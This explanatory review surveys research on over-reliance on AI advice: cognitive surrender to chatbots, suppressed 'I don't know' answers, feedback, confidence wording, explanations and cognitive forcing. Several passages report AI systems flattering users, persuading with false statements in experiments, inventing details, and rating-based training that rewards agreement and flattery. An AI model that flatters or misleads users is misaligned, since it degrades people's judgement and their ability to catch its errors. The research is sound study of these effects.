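The chatbot also made people more confident. In the first experiment, average confidence was 77% among those who had the chatbot and 65% among those who worked alone. People who faced more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. Both groups' confidence exceeded their accuracy, by about 26 percentage points with the chatbot and 20 without it.

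### How many errors did the chatbot cause?

Reports of this research put the share of wrong answers that people accepted at either 80% or 73%. Both figures come from the paper, and both cover only the puzzles on which a participant opened the chatbot and it was wrong. Participants gave the chatbot's answer on 79.8% of these puzzles in the first experiment and on 73.2% across all three experiments. Across all three, they rejected the chatbot's answer and found the right one on 19.7% of these puzzles, and rejected it but were still wrong on 7.1%.

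Neither figure measures how many errors the chatbot caused, because people who work alone also fall for the tempting answer. In the first experiment, wrong answers from the chatbot lowered accuracy by 14.3 points, but participants opened it on only 52.8% of the puzzles where its answer was wrong. If the chatbot made no difference when it stayed closed, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points (14.3 / 0.528) when they opened it. Participants repeated about 80 of every 100 wrong answers they asked for, so they would probably have got about 53 of those 100 puzzles wrong without help.

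In the first experiment, people with a chatbot that was wrong half the time solved about 51% of the puzzles overall, while people who worked alone solved 46%. A right answer from the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 points, but a wrong one lowered it by only 14, since many people would have made the same mistake on their own. If people always behaved this way, a chatbot would improve accuracy as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time.

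Current models make far fewer mistakes on puzzles like these. With a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, the same behaviour would give an accuracy of about 69%. Somebody who copied every answer would score 95%. Most of the shortfall would come from people who left the chatbot closed and got the puzzle wrong by themselves, which is under-reliance. (People might also open a better chatbot more often and check it less, so these figures are only a rough guide.)

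### Surrender and offloading

Shaw and Nave distinguish surrender from *cognitive offloading*, in which a person hands over part of a task but still judges the result. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of mathematics students, gives the example of a calculator, which does the arithmetic but leaves the student to work out which sums to do. A student who surrenders takes the AI's solution as their own with hardly any scrutiny. Shaw and Nave also intend surrender to be broader than automation bias, since they use it for a general disposition to depend on the machine and automation bias for particular errors.

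They fit this into a larger theory. Psychologists often divide thinking into a fast, intuitive "System 1" and a slow, deliberate "System 2", and Shaw and Nave add AI as a "System 3" outside the brain. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), they argue that System 3 now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do, though seven puzzles are limited evidence for such a broad claim.

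The experiments also don't measure surrender directly. Shaw and Nave count a person as surrendering if they followed a wrong answer, and as offloading if they rejected it and got the puzzle right. But someone who worked through the bat-and-ball puzzle, arrived at 10 cents and then found that the chatbot agreed would count as surrendering, even though they had formed their own view. A person could also count as offloading without delegating any of the work, if they ignored the chatbot's answer and solved the puzzle alone. Someone who copied a right answer without reading the explanation would count as neither.

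To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know what people thought before they opened the chatbot and whether they tested its explanation afterwards. The personality data help only a little. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer wrong answers, but they may have been less inclined to surrender or may just have spotted the mistakes because they could solve the puzzles. People who said they trusted AI followed more wrong answers, but they answered that questionnaire after the task.

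Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be sensible when the system is better than the person, but they worry that people may not know when or why they have deferred.

### Time limits, pay and feedback

In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, a 30-second limit on each puzzle lowered accuracy without the chatbot from 47% to 33%. Under the same limit, people who opened the chatbot at least twice scored 71% when it was right and 12% when it was wrong.

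In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and found out immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% for participants without pay or feedback. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, 92% compared with 88%, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

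But the group given pay and feedback also did much better on the one puzzle that each person had to solve without the chatbot. Measured against that higher baseline, wrong advice hurt them at least as much as it hurt the other group, lowering their accuracy by about 19 points compared with about 12. Pay and feedback seem to have made people think harder in general, but wrong answers from the chatbot still undid a good part of the benefit.

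Shaw and Nave always gave pay and feedback together, so their experiment can't show which one helped. Other researchers have since tested each separately.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave did not measure whether people left questions unanswered, which is sometimes the best response. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and always let them decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online so that the AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, would tend to make up answers, and its answers were nearly always wrong.

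In the first of five experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. The AI sometimes failed to respond, so the second experiment used recorded wrong answers instead. There, people declined 44% of the questions without AI and 3% with it. Across all groups not paid for accuracy, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with AI got 9.2%.

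The researchers measured confidence in only one experiment. Without AI, people rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 on average and got 28% of the questions right, so they judged their own knowledge fairly well. With AI, their average confidence rose to 76, but they got 10% right.

In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for "I don't know". The table shows results from the first experiment that reminded people of this rule at every question. The last column is the remainder after subtracting the other two.

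| Per 100 questions | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 28 | 32 | 40 |
| AI available, no payment | 11 | 2 | 87 |
| No AI, payment | 27 | 41 | 32 |
| AI available, payment | 16 | 8 | 76 |

Without payment, the AI led people to give 47 more wrong answers per 100 questions. About 30 of these replaced an "I don't know" and 17 replaced a right answer that people knew or would have guessed.

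Payment helped a little, reducing the number of questions on which people consulted the AI from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six and raising their accuracy from 11% to 16%. Accuracy rose by seven percentage points in the other two experiments with payment. In one of them the AI's answer appeared automatically beside every question, so people could improve only by overruling it. Still, under the payment rule in the table, the average person would have lost about 36 cents with AI, compared with 3 cents without it.

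### Was it unreasonable to trust the AI?

The participants in Marcoccia and colleagues' study had little reason to expect an AI that was nearly always wrong. They never saw the model's name, and the AI they knew from daily life was probably much better. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the other five. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the AI in the study was so unreliable, its users can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, but whether it is sensible to delegate depends on what a person has reason to believe about the tool.

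When a right answer won 10 cents and a wrong one lost 10 cents, participants could expect to gain by answering whenever their chance of being right was above 50%. Anyone who believed that the AI was right three times out of four, which would fit the confidence that participants reported, had good reason to copy it every time. In the groups without payment, a wrong answer cost nothing, so honesty was the only reason to admit ignorance.

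Some of the missing "I don't know" answers may not have been judgements about uncertainty, because the researchers also counted blank responses and random typing as "I don't know". Somebody who wants to finish quickly can leave the box blank when there is no AI and copy the AI's answer when there is one. The rate of "I don't know" answers is also sensitive to small changes in the set-up. In the experiment that asked people how confident they were, only 17% of answers without AI or payment were "I don't know", perhaps because the confidence question encouraged people to guess.

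No group in the experiments received the same wrong answers from a friend or a search engine, so the results do not show that AI in particular stops people from admitting they don't know something. A friend who confidently gave a wrong answer might have had the same effect.

The finding about confidence is better supported. People rated their own knowledge of the films accurately without the AI, but they did not sense anything wrong when the AI began to invent details. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that a search may turn up conflicting sources, which gives a person some reason to pause, whereas a chatbot returns a single decisive answer.

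### Learning that a chatbot is wrong

Nobody seems to have repeated Shaw and Nave's experiments exactly, but *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when people discuss several questions with the same chatbot. Participants first answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of them with a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular answer, true or false. The fifth question was the test, and before it some chatbots had been right on all four earlier questions, some on half and some on none.

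In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after every conversation. On the fifth question, the chatbot always argued against the student's original answer. If it had been right on all the earlier questions, 95% of students switched, compared with 80% if it had been right on half of them and 61% if it had been wrong on all of them. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance, because they had picked the question each student was least sure about.

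The students who used the consistently wrong chatbot knew it was unreliable, rating how often it had said incorrect things at 5.6 on a seven-point scale. Most of them followed it anyway, although there were only two possible answers and they could have used it as a guide by choosing the opposite of what it recommended. The flight-simulator students similarly obeyed an aid whose reliability they underestimated.

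People learned something about which chatbot to trust only when they received feedback. Jones and colleagues report that with feedback, people adopted the answer of a consistently right chatbot 67% of the time and that of a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. People relied heavily on a good chatbot from the beginning, and only evidence of mistakes reduced their reliance.

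Together with the other experiments, this suggests that feedback produced much of the effect in Shaw and Nave's third experiment. When Marcoccia and colleagues used payment alone, accuracy with AI rose by only five to seven points. The tasks were different, so the comparison is loose, but feedback would be expected to matter because payment gives people a motive to reject wrong answers without helping them identify which answers are wrong.

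People often don't find out whether a chatbot's answer was right. They mostly ask about things they don't already know, and the results of advice about a diet or a career may take years to appear and have many other causes. By contrast, a programmer whose code crashes learns within seconds that something is wrong. Over-reliance is therefore likely to last longest on questions where nobody checks the answer.

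Jones and colleagues also compared chatbots with human advisers. In their fourth experiment, which gave feedback, participants adopted the chatbot's answer 83% of the time and another participant's 65% of the time. The human advisers wrote their own messages, so participants may have followed the chatbot more often because it argued better, not because they especially trusted AI. Unlike ordinary assistants, the chatbots in this research were also instructed to persuade, including by saying false things.

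### What people do in ordinary conversations

Laboratory researchers plant errors in the AI's answers so that they know when it is wrong. Records of real conversations show how people normally behave, but usually not whether the AI's answer was right.

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined nearly half a million chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message. In about 369,000 of these pairs, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation. Users asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer, in 28.7% of those pairs and continued without visible objection in the rest.

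The 71% rate of carrying on isn't comparable to the 73% of wrong answers that people followed in Shaw and Nave's experiments, because most of the answers in real conversations may have been right, and accepting those was no mistake. Users may also have checked answers elsewhere, as the records don't include web searches or clicks on links. But the rate may also understate how often people went unchecked, because the study counts asking a chatbot whether it is sure as checking, although this only consults the source of the claim again. A language model sorted the messages into these categories, and the conversations came from people who had chosen to share them.

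Checking the answers would often have taken some effort. Almost a third of them appealed to an outside authority, such as "research" or "experts", but only 1.3% of the answers contained a written-out web address. Some answers may have shown sources on the user's screen that were lost when the conversation was saved.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers work. They looked for three ways a conversation can leave a person worse off: the person comes to believe something false, makes a moral judgement that isn't really their own, or acts against their own values. Because a person's true values are seldom clear from a transcript, they mainly measured the *potential* for each of these. Claude Opus 4.5, another Anthropic model, rated the conversations from "none"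 to "severe".

Severe cases were rare. The most common type, in which the AI confirmed a delusion or invented information, made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At a hundred million conversations a day, that rate would produce about 76,000 such cases daily. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for at least one type, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

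Some of these conversations closely fit the idea of a person having no view of their own. In one group, users repeatedly asked the AI what to say to a romantic partner, and it supplied complete messages with emojis and advice on how many hours to wait before sending them. The users seem to have sent these with few changes. Some people later regretted sending messages drafted by an AI and said things like "it wasn't me".

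The low rates are compatible with the laboratory results because the two kinds of research measure different things. Sharma and colleagues do not treat deference as harmful in itself, and their screening removed purely technical conversations, so a student who copied a wrong answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle would be unlikely to count toward the rates. The rates also depend on how well one AI model can judge conversations with another. Its ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95% of test cases, but the scale has only four levels, and the model could confuse "moderate" with "severe" and still be within one level.

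The clearest signs of actual harm, such as a user expressing regret or acting on a false belief, were rarer still. The AI rater found that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had taken actions they had reason to regret in 0.018%. Sharma and colleagues regard these as minimum figures, because someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

### Confident wording and how developers train for it

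Shaw and Nave tested only a chatbot that always sounded confident. If chatbots expressed doubt when they were likely to be wrong, users would get some of the warning that feedback provides. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, people interpret unhedged statements as confident, and so may overestimate how reliable they are.

Models have not been good at expressing doubt. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites 2023 research in which models put their own confidence at 94% on average, regardless of how good their explanations were. It also cites later work which found that models use few hedging words because they favour decisive, helpful answers. The 2023 figure describes models that are now very old, but in any model, stated confidence is useful only if it is lower when the answer is wrong. For the same reason, a chatbot that said "I may be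 mistaken" every time would not help users identify its mistakes.

The evidence is mixed on whether hedging makes people check a chatbot's answers. Biswas and Lin found that when an answer contained uncertain wording, users were slightly more likely to ask for confirmation than to dispute it. They couldn't tell whether the wording caused this difference, because a model may hedge on the questions users would have checked anyway.

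The experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) varied how an AI showed its uncertainty. Marking it on individual words or word fragments made people agree with the AI more often. Giving one level of uncertainty for the whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers, as did marking uncertainty in the relations between parts of the answer. When the relations were marked, people also clicked on fewer links and made fewer web searches, apparently because they used the AI's account of its uncertainty as a substitute for checking.

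Flattery may also matter. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, flattering the participant was the tactic most strongly associated with a chatbot getting its way, although the researchers did not assign tactics at random.

Developers partly choose this behaviour when they train a model. OpenAI publishes a model specification and Anthropic a constitution, which set out how their models should behave, and Sharma and colleagues note that developers often generate training material from such documents. But developers still rely heavily on people's ratings of answers, and raters often prefer a confident answer whether or not it is correct. Ratings can also teach a model to agree with people and flatter them.

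Users' ratings of Claude show the same conflict. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of "thumbs up" ratings than the average conversation. These conversations also appear to have become more common among rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, but a change in who gives ratings could explain it.

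Sharma and colleagues then tested a *preference model*, a program used in training to score possible answers by how likely people are to prefer them. Although it was explicitly trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes gave the higher score to an answer with more potential to displace the user's own judgement. Perhaps ratings made in the moment are a poor guide to what people would want on reflection. The researchers also consider it possible that many people really do want to defer.

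## Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

A chatbot that gives a single confident answer leaves its user little to check. Supporters of explainable AI want systems to show their reasons as well. Suppose a model advises a loan officer to refuse an applicant because of a missed payment, and the officer knows that the bank caused the missed payment. The officer can tell that the advice is mistaken, and reject it, only if the system shows that reason.

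Supporters of explanations also argue that people deserve reasons for decisions that affect them. A loan applicant, for example, can't dispute a missed payment without knowing that it counted against them. This argument would hold even if explanations didn't improve the judgement of loan officers and other users of the AI, which is what most experiments measure.

### Explanations and oversight in research policy and law

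From 2017 to 2021, the US military research agency DARPA ran a programme on explainable AI to help people understand AI systems, trust them appropriately and manage them effectively. An explanation fails by that standard if it makes people trust a faulty system more.

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires designers to address the risk of over-reliance. Under Article 14, people must be able to effectively oversee "high-risk" AI, such as systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Those overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output, override it and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, which the article calls automation bias.

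These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. A separate article of the law gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system plays a part in a decision that significantly affects them.

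Being aware of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it, since teaching Skitka's flight-simulator students about it reduced only their commission errors.

Ben Green makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that they depend on people to oversee an algorithm's decisions, which the evidence suggests people can't do reliably. The policies may therefore do harm by making a faulty algorithm look safe and letting the agency that bought it avoid blame. Green would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they adopt it.

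Explanations are one possible answer to Green. If they gave overseers the ability to spot mistakes, the assumption behind the policies would be sound.

### Better judgement or more agreement?

An explanation can raise people's accuracy without helping them judge advice. If an AI is more accurate than its users, anything that persuades them to agree with it more often will improve their scores. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found this problem in earlier research that seemed to favour explanations. In one study, people sorting genuine hotel reviews from fake ones were right 51% of the time without help and 75% with explained advice, but the AI alone scored 87%.

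Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which the AI was about as good as a person. Some participants decided whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, a task the AI got right 84% of the time. Others answered logic questions from a law-school admission test, which the AI got right 65% of the time. The researchers recruited 1,626 people, and about a hundred completed each version of each task.

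Everyone who had the AI saw its answer and its level of confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which highlighted the most influential words in a review or gave a short argument for an answer to a logic question. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when highlights were added. People with the AI beat both people alone and the AI alone on all three tasks, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their scores on any task.

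On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, but the overall scores concealed this. But when the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw highlights did about 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Most of those mistakes were easy to spot, and participants found out after every review whether they had been right, so they may have learned to ignore the AI.

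The logic questions were a particularly hard test because readers couldn't reject a wrong answer just for having a clumsy explanation. No software of the time could produce usable arguments for these questions, so the researchers wrote the arguments by hand, including one for each wrong answer in the same style as those for the right answers. Chatbots can now produce this kind of argument, as ChatGPT did when it generated arguments for wrong answers to Shaw and Nave's puzzles.

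Bansal and colleagues also tested a display that, for the half of the reviews on which the AI was least confident, highlighted the words supporting each possible answer. People agreed with the AI less often on these reviews, but their overall accuracy did not improve. The AI's confidence was a fairly good guide to where it was wrong, since 7 of its 8 mistakes on each set of 50 reviews fell in the less confident half. But it was still right on 18 of those 25 reviews, so people who doubted it without being able to tell which 7 answers were wrong would lose more right answers than they gained.

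Participants' opinions were a poor guide to what worked. On the beer reviews, 57% of people who saw just the AI's confidence found its help useful. Another group saw highlights that a researcher had picked by hand, which showed both sides when the AI was unsure. In that group, 70% found the AI's help useful, although the highlights did not significantly improve accuracy.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

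Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that explanations in earlier experiments saved people almost no work. Reading an argument about a logic question takes about as much effort as answering the question, so someone avoiding effort will do neither. They expected explanations to reduce over-reliance only where checking the explanation is much easier than doing the task.

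One study tested this with mazes. Participants had to work out which of four exits was correct, and a simulated AI named the correct exit 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

In the first experiment, with 340 people, highlighted routes reduced over-reliance on the AI and improved accuracy in large mazes (50 by 50 squares), but made no clear difference to over-reliance in small (10 by 10) or medium (25 by 25) ones. Written directions ("left, up, right") take more effort to follow, and people who got them relied on wrong answers about as much as people who got no explanation.

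The most obvious display colored the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall. Nobody who saw this display accepted a wrong answer, but only 15 people saw it, and the researchers recruited them after the other groups.

The theory behind these experiments treats over-reliance as a choice, though not always a conscious one. People weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain by it. In a simple version, a check is worthwhile if

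cost of checking < (1 − *p*) × *d* × *V*

where *p* is the aid's accuracy, *d* is the share of its mistakes that the check would correct, and *V* is what a right answer is worth to the person.

Suppose choosing the wrong exit from a real maze adds ten minutes of walking. The aid is right 80% of the time, and a check corrects every mistake. Checking therefore saves an average of 0.2 × 10 = 2 minutes, so it is worthwhile if it takes less than two minutes. The checking times below are invented, but they reproduce the pattern for the small and large mazes.

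| Maze | What the aid shows | Time to check | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Answer only | 1 minute | Yes |
| Small | Answer and highlighted route | 30 seconds | Yes |
| Large | Answer only | 5 minutes | No |
| Large | Answer and written directions | 4 minutes | No |
| Large | Answer and highlighted route | 1 minute | Yes |

On the small maze, a sensible person checks the AI's answer with or without the highlighted route, so the route doesn't affect over-reliance. On the large maze, the highlighted route makes checking worthwhile.

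A bigger reward can have the same effect. If a wrong exit wasted 50 minutes, a check of up to ten minutes would be worthwhile, so the person would solve even the large maze without an explanation. In an experiment with 114 people, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that a bonus of 50 cents per correct maze reduced over-reliance compared with a bonus of 1 cent.

The results from the medium mazes fit the theory less well. As the researchers had predicted, people accepted more wrong answers on these than on the small mazes, but highlighted routes did not clearly help. The researchers suggest that the medium mazes weren't hard enough. That may be right, but the theory is difficult to refute unless they specify in advance how hard a maze must be for highlighted routes to help.

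Most mistakes are also harder to see than a route through a wall. A fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis, for example, may contain nothing a reader can recognize as false. If readers caught only three mistakes in ten by reading the argument, the break-even time in the example would fall from two minutes to 36 seconds. Marcoccia and colleagues' film questions were an extreme case, because nothing on the screen helped people check the AI's answer.

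If the aid in the example were right 98% of the time, even a perfect check would be worth only 12 seconds of the user's time. Skipping the check would then make sense for the user, but perhaps not for the people affected by the decision. A loan officer who wrongly refuses an applicant may lose very little, while the applicant may lose a home. One way to give people a larger stake in being right is to hold them accountable for their accuracy, which reduced students' errors in the flight-simulator research.

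### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing leaves the explanation as it is and changes when or how people see it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognized and suggested replacements, showing how much carbohydrate each would save and how similar it would taste. On a quarter of the meals, the AI missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else. A careful user could notice the error because an ingredient such as rice was missing from the list.

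The researchers compared three forms of cognitive forcing. Some people had to click a button to see the advice, some had to answer before seeing it, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it to appear. Others saw the advice and explanation immediately, or had no AI. The results below are from 199 participants and cover only the task of identifying the main source of carbohydrates.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
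|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced the damage from wrong advice by just under half, but overall accuracy barely changed. Judging from the averages, people's accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%. Making people think first seems to have led them to reject some good advice along with the bad. Cognitive forcing would still be worthwhile where following a wrong recommendation does more harm than ignoring a right one.

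Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, but the evidence for this is mixed. People's wish to use the system did not differ significantly with cognitive forcing (3.62 on a five-point scale) and without it (3.78), although they found cognitive forcing more complex. The claim rests mainly on correlations showing that people who liked and trusted a system more did worse when it was wrong. That could be because comfortable designs make people careless, or because people who don't notice a system's mistakes rate it more highly.

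People who enjoy thinking hard gained more from cognitive forcing on one measure. When the AI was wrong, they found both the right ingredient and the best replacement 11% of the time, up from 2%, while everyone else went from 3% to 6%. But both groups improved by about 20 percentage points on the easier task of finding the main source of carbohydrates.

A more recent experiment casts doubt on the most common form of cognitive forcing, which is making people answer before they see the AI's advice. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, asked 298 people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants saw each student's record and a prediction from a simulated AI that was right in 11 of the 15 cases. The half who had to answer first had roughly 60% higher odds of accepting wrong advice than those who saw the prediction immediately.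 Explanations had no significant effect on over-reliance.

Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already thought about a case were more open to the AI's advice. The result could also be specific to this task, since everyone saw the same four wrong predictions. Still, it weakens the idea that forming their own answer first protects people against bad advice.

### Written reasons and source documents

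Chatbots have made plain-language explanations easy to produce. In Mishra, Holstein and colleagues' *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), 240 people in Germany and Austria judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also saw a short written explanation of the advice.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
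|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% |

Only the increase in accepting right advice was statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest change in how people handled wrong advice. Overall accuracy rose from about 62% to 65%. Participants would have scored 75% by copying the AI every time. When they overruled it, they introduced a mistake more than twice as often as they corrected one. The explanations seem to have helped mainly by making people agree more often with an AI that was better at the task than they were.

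Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and on the car's specifications alone, along with the overall advice. These participants accepted more of the right advice but rejected only 36% of the wrong advice, compared with 42% for people who didn't see the separate verdicts.

The extra verdicts changed people's decisions only when the verdicts agreed with each other. Relying on that agreement was a mistake in this experiment, because the researchers had arranged for the advice to be no more accurate in those cases. But participants couldn't know that, and agreement between two sources is usually evidence that they are right, although weaker evidence when both verdicts come from the same model, as they did here.

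Explanations may also change how responsible people feel. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues had 200 people judge whether cars were worth more than $15,000, with or without explanations of the AI's estimates. People who saw explanations found the AI easier to understand, and finding it easier to understand was linked to fewer switches from a right answer to a wrong one. But it was also linked to more trust in the AI's competence and a stronger sense that the AI was responsible for the result, both of which were linked to more switches of this kind.

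The researchers assigned the explanations at random but only measured trust and the sense of responsibility, using a questionnaire after the task. People who had followed the AI may have given it more of the responsibility afterwards. If explanations do lead people to give the AI more of the responsibility, they would weaken one reason for having a human overseer, which is that somebody answers for the decision.

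Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, studied written reasons for AI recommendations in real work. An earlier version, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2024), describes the setting as MIT Solve, a programme that supports new approaches to social problems. In the study, 72 experts and 156 volunteers from its community screened 48 proposals. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with written reasons.

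Across 3,002 decisions, screeners with AI were 19% more likely to decide as it recommended than screeners working alone, especially when it recommended rejection. They also screened better than people working alone, whether or not the AI gave written reasons. Adding written reasons made screeners follow the AI more often but did not improve their decisions further. They were more likely to follow it when its reasons were persuasive and consistent across the criteria.

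Lane and colleagues also found signs that written reasons may lead screeners to reject more of the promising but unconventional proposals. Such mistakes are hard to discover because later judges never see the rejected proposals. Over-reliance at the screening stage can therefore narrow the final judges' options, even if they evaluate the remaining proposals perfectly.

An AI can show people the material behind its answer instead of giving them reasons. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, had 208 people assess eight factual claims, such as whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as it took to build. An AI judged each claim true or false and stated how certain it was. Participants could accept the verdict or ask for more research, and they could open the two documents the AI had based it on. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict, and others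 an explanation of the AI's uncertainty.

Participants accepted 73% of the AI's right verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones, whichever type of explanation they saw. That 37-point gap is much larger than the 13-point gap in the used-car experiment, where people with explanations accepted 75% of right advice and 62% of wrong advice. But the tasks are too different for a fair comparison, partly because asking for more research is easier than committing to the opposite answer. Since everyone could open the documents, the experiment can't show how much the documents helped.

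Explanations led people to read less. Among those who saw none, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups that saw explanations. Some people seem to have used the summary of the evidence in place of some of the documents. That saves time if the summary is accurate, and there was no clear sign that it made people worse at spotting wrong verdicts.

The documents were also easy to reach. Warren and colleagues cite earlier research in which people clicked on at least one of a chatbot's sources only 22–28% of the time. In their own experiment, the text opened beside the claim, and 64% of people read or at least opened both documents every time. The cost-of-checking model predicts that people will check more when sources are easier to reach, but participants may also have been more diligent because they knew they were in an experiment.

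The AI's stated certainty was less helpful. People accepted 63% of the verdicts it gave with high certainty and 47% of those it gave with low certainty, but the researchers had selected the claims so that the AI was equally likely to be right in both cases.

### People with AI, compared with the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and people with AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

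| Experiments | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between given options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 |
| People better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |

The gain in creative work could be due to chance, since only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks. But the difference between creative work and decisions was statistically significant.

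Whether people or the AI were better at the task to begin with made the largest difference. In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time both at telling fake hotel reviews from genuine ones and at identifying birds. People judging the reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognizing when the AI is wrong.

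Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis found no significant difference in results between experiments in which the AI explained itself and those in which it didn't, or between those that showed the AI's confidence and those that didn't. They think researchers should spend less time on both features. That may go too far, because the analysis grouped together every kind of explanation, and the average could hide the benefit of a kind that makes mistakes easy to find. The analysis also measured overall performance, so it would miss the effects of explanations that help when the AI is right and do equal harm when it is wrong. But it is evidence against the idea that adding an explanation of any sort will usually improve decisions.

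The experiments end in mid-2023, so they mostly predate the chatbots people now use. AI has since overtaken people on many more tasks. If the pattern in the table still holds, letting a person overrule the AI will now more often make decisions worse on average, as it did for most of the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study. But a new kind of system might change the pattern, for instance by letting people question its answers.

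These results support part of Green's objection. Having the right to override an AI doesn't help people tell when they should. But oversight can also serve to prevent rare and very serious mistakes. Someone who slightly lowers a system's accuracy on routine cases may still prevent one, and this would hardly affect the averages in these experiments.

Perhaps people and AI should do different parts of a job instead of both making the whole decision. Only three of the experiments tested this with a division fixed in advance. The average gain was 0.22 standard deviations, but with so few experiments it could easily be due to chance.

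### Evidence without a recommendation

Tim Miller, a computer scientist who studies explanation, proposes removing the recommendation. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues that when a system recommends an answer and then explains it, people can only accept or reject that answer. Miller's alternative, *evaluative AI*, gives people evidence for and against each hypothesis they are considering and lets them choose.

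A doctor who suspects pneumonia, for example, could ask the system which of the patient's symptoms and test results fit that diagnosis and which don't, then do the same for heart failure. A conventional aid would name pneumonia and list the findings that support it, which would give little help to a doctor who suspected heart failure.

This design removes the easiest form of over-reliance, because there is no answer to copy. It also resembles how people used the documents in Warren and colleagues' study. In early trial sessions, participants asked whether each claim was true or false often concentrated on the evidence and ignored the AI's verdict. The researchers had to change the question to make people pay attention to the AI.

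Le, Miller and colleagues tested the proposal in *Towards the New XAI* (2024). People who saw evidence for and against each hypothesis made more accurate decisions, and relied less on the AI, than people who received a recommendation or only an explanation. They were also slightly more likely to under-rely on the AI. This would do more harm with a more accurate system, because the advice people rejected would more often be right.

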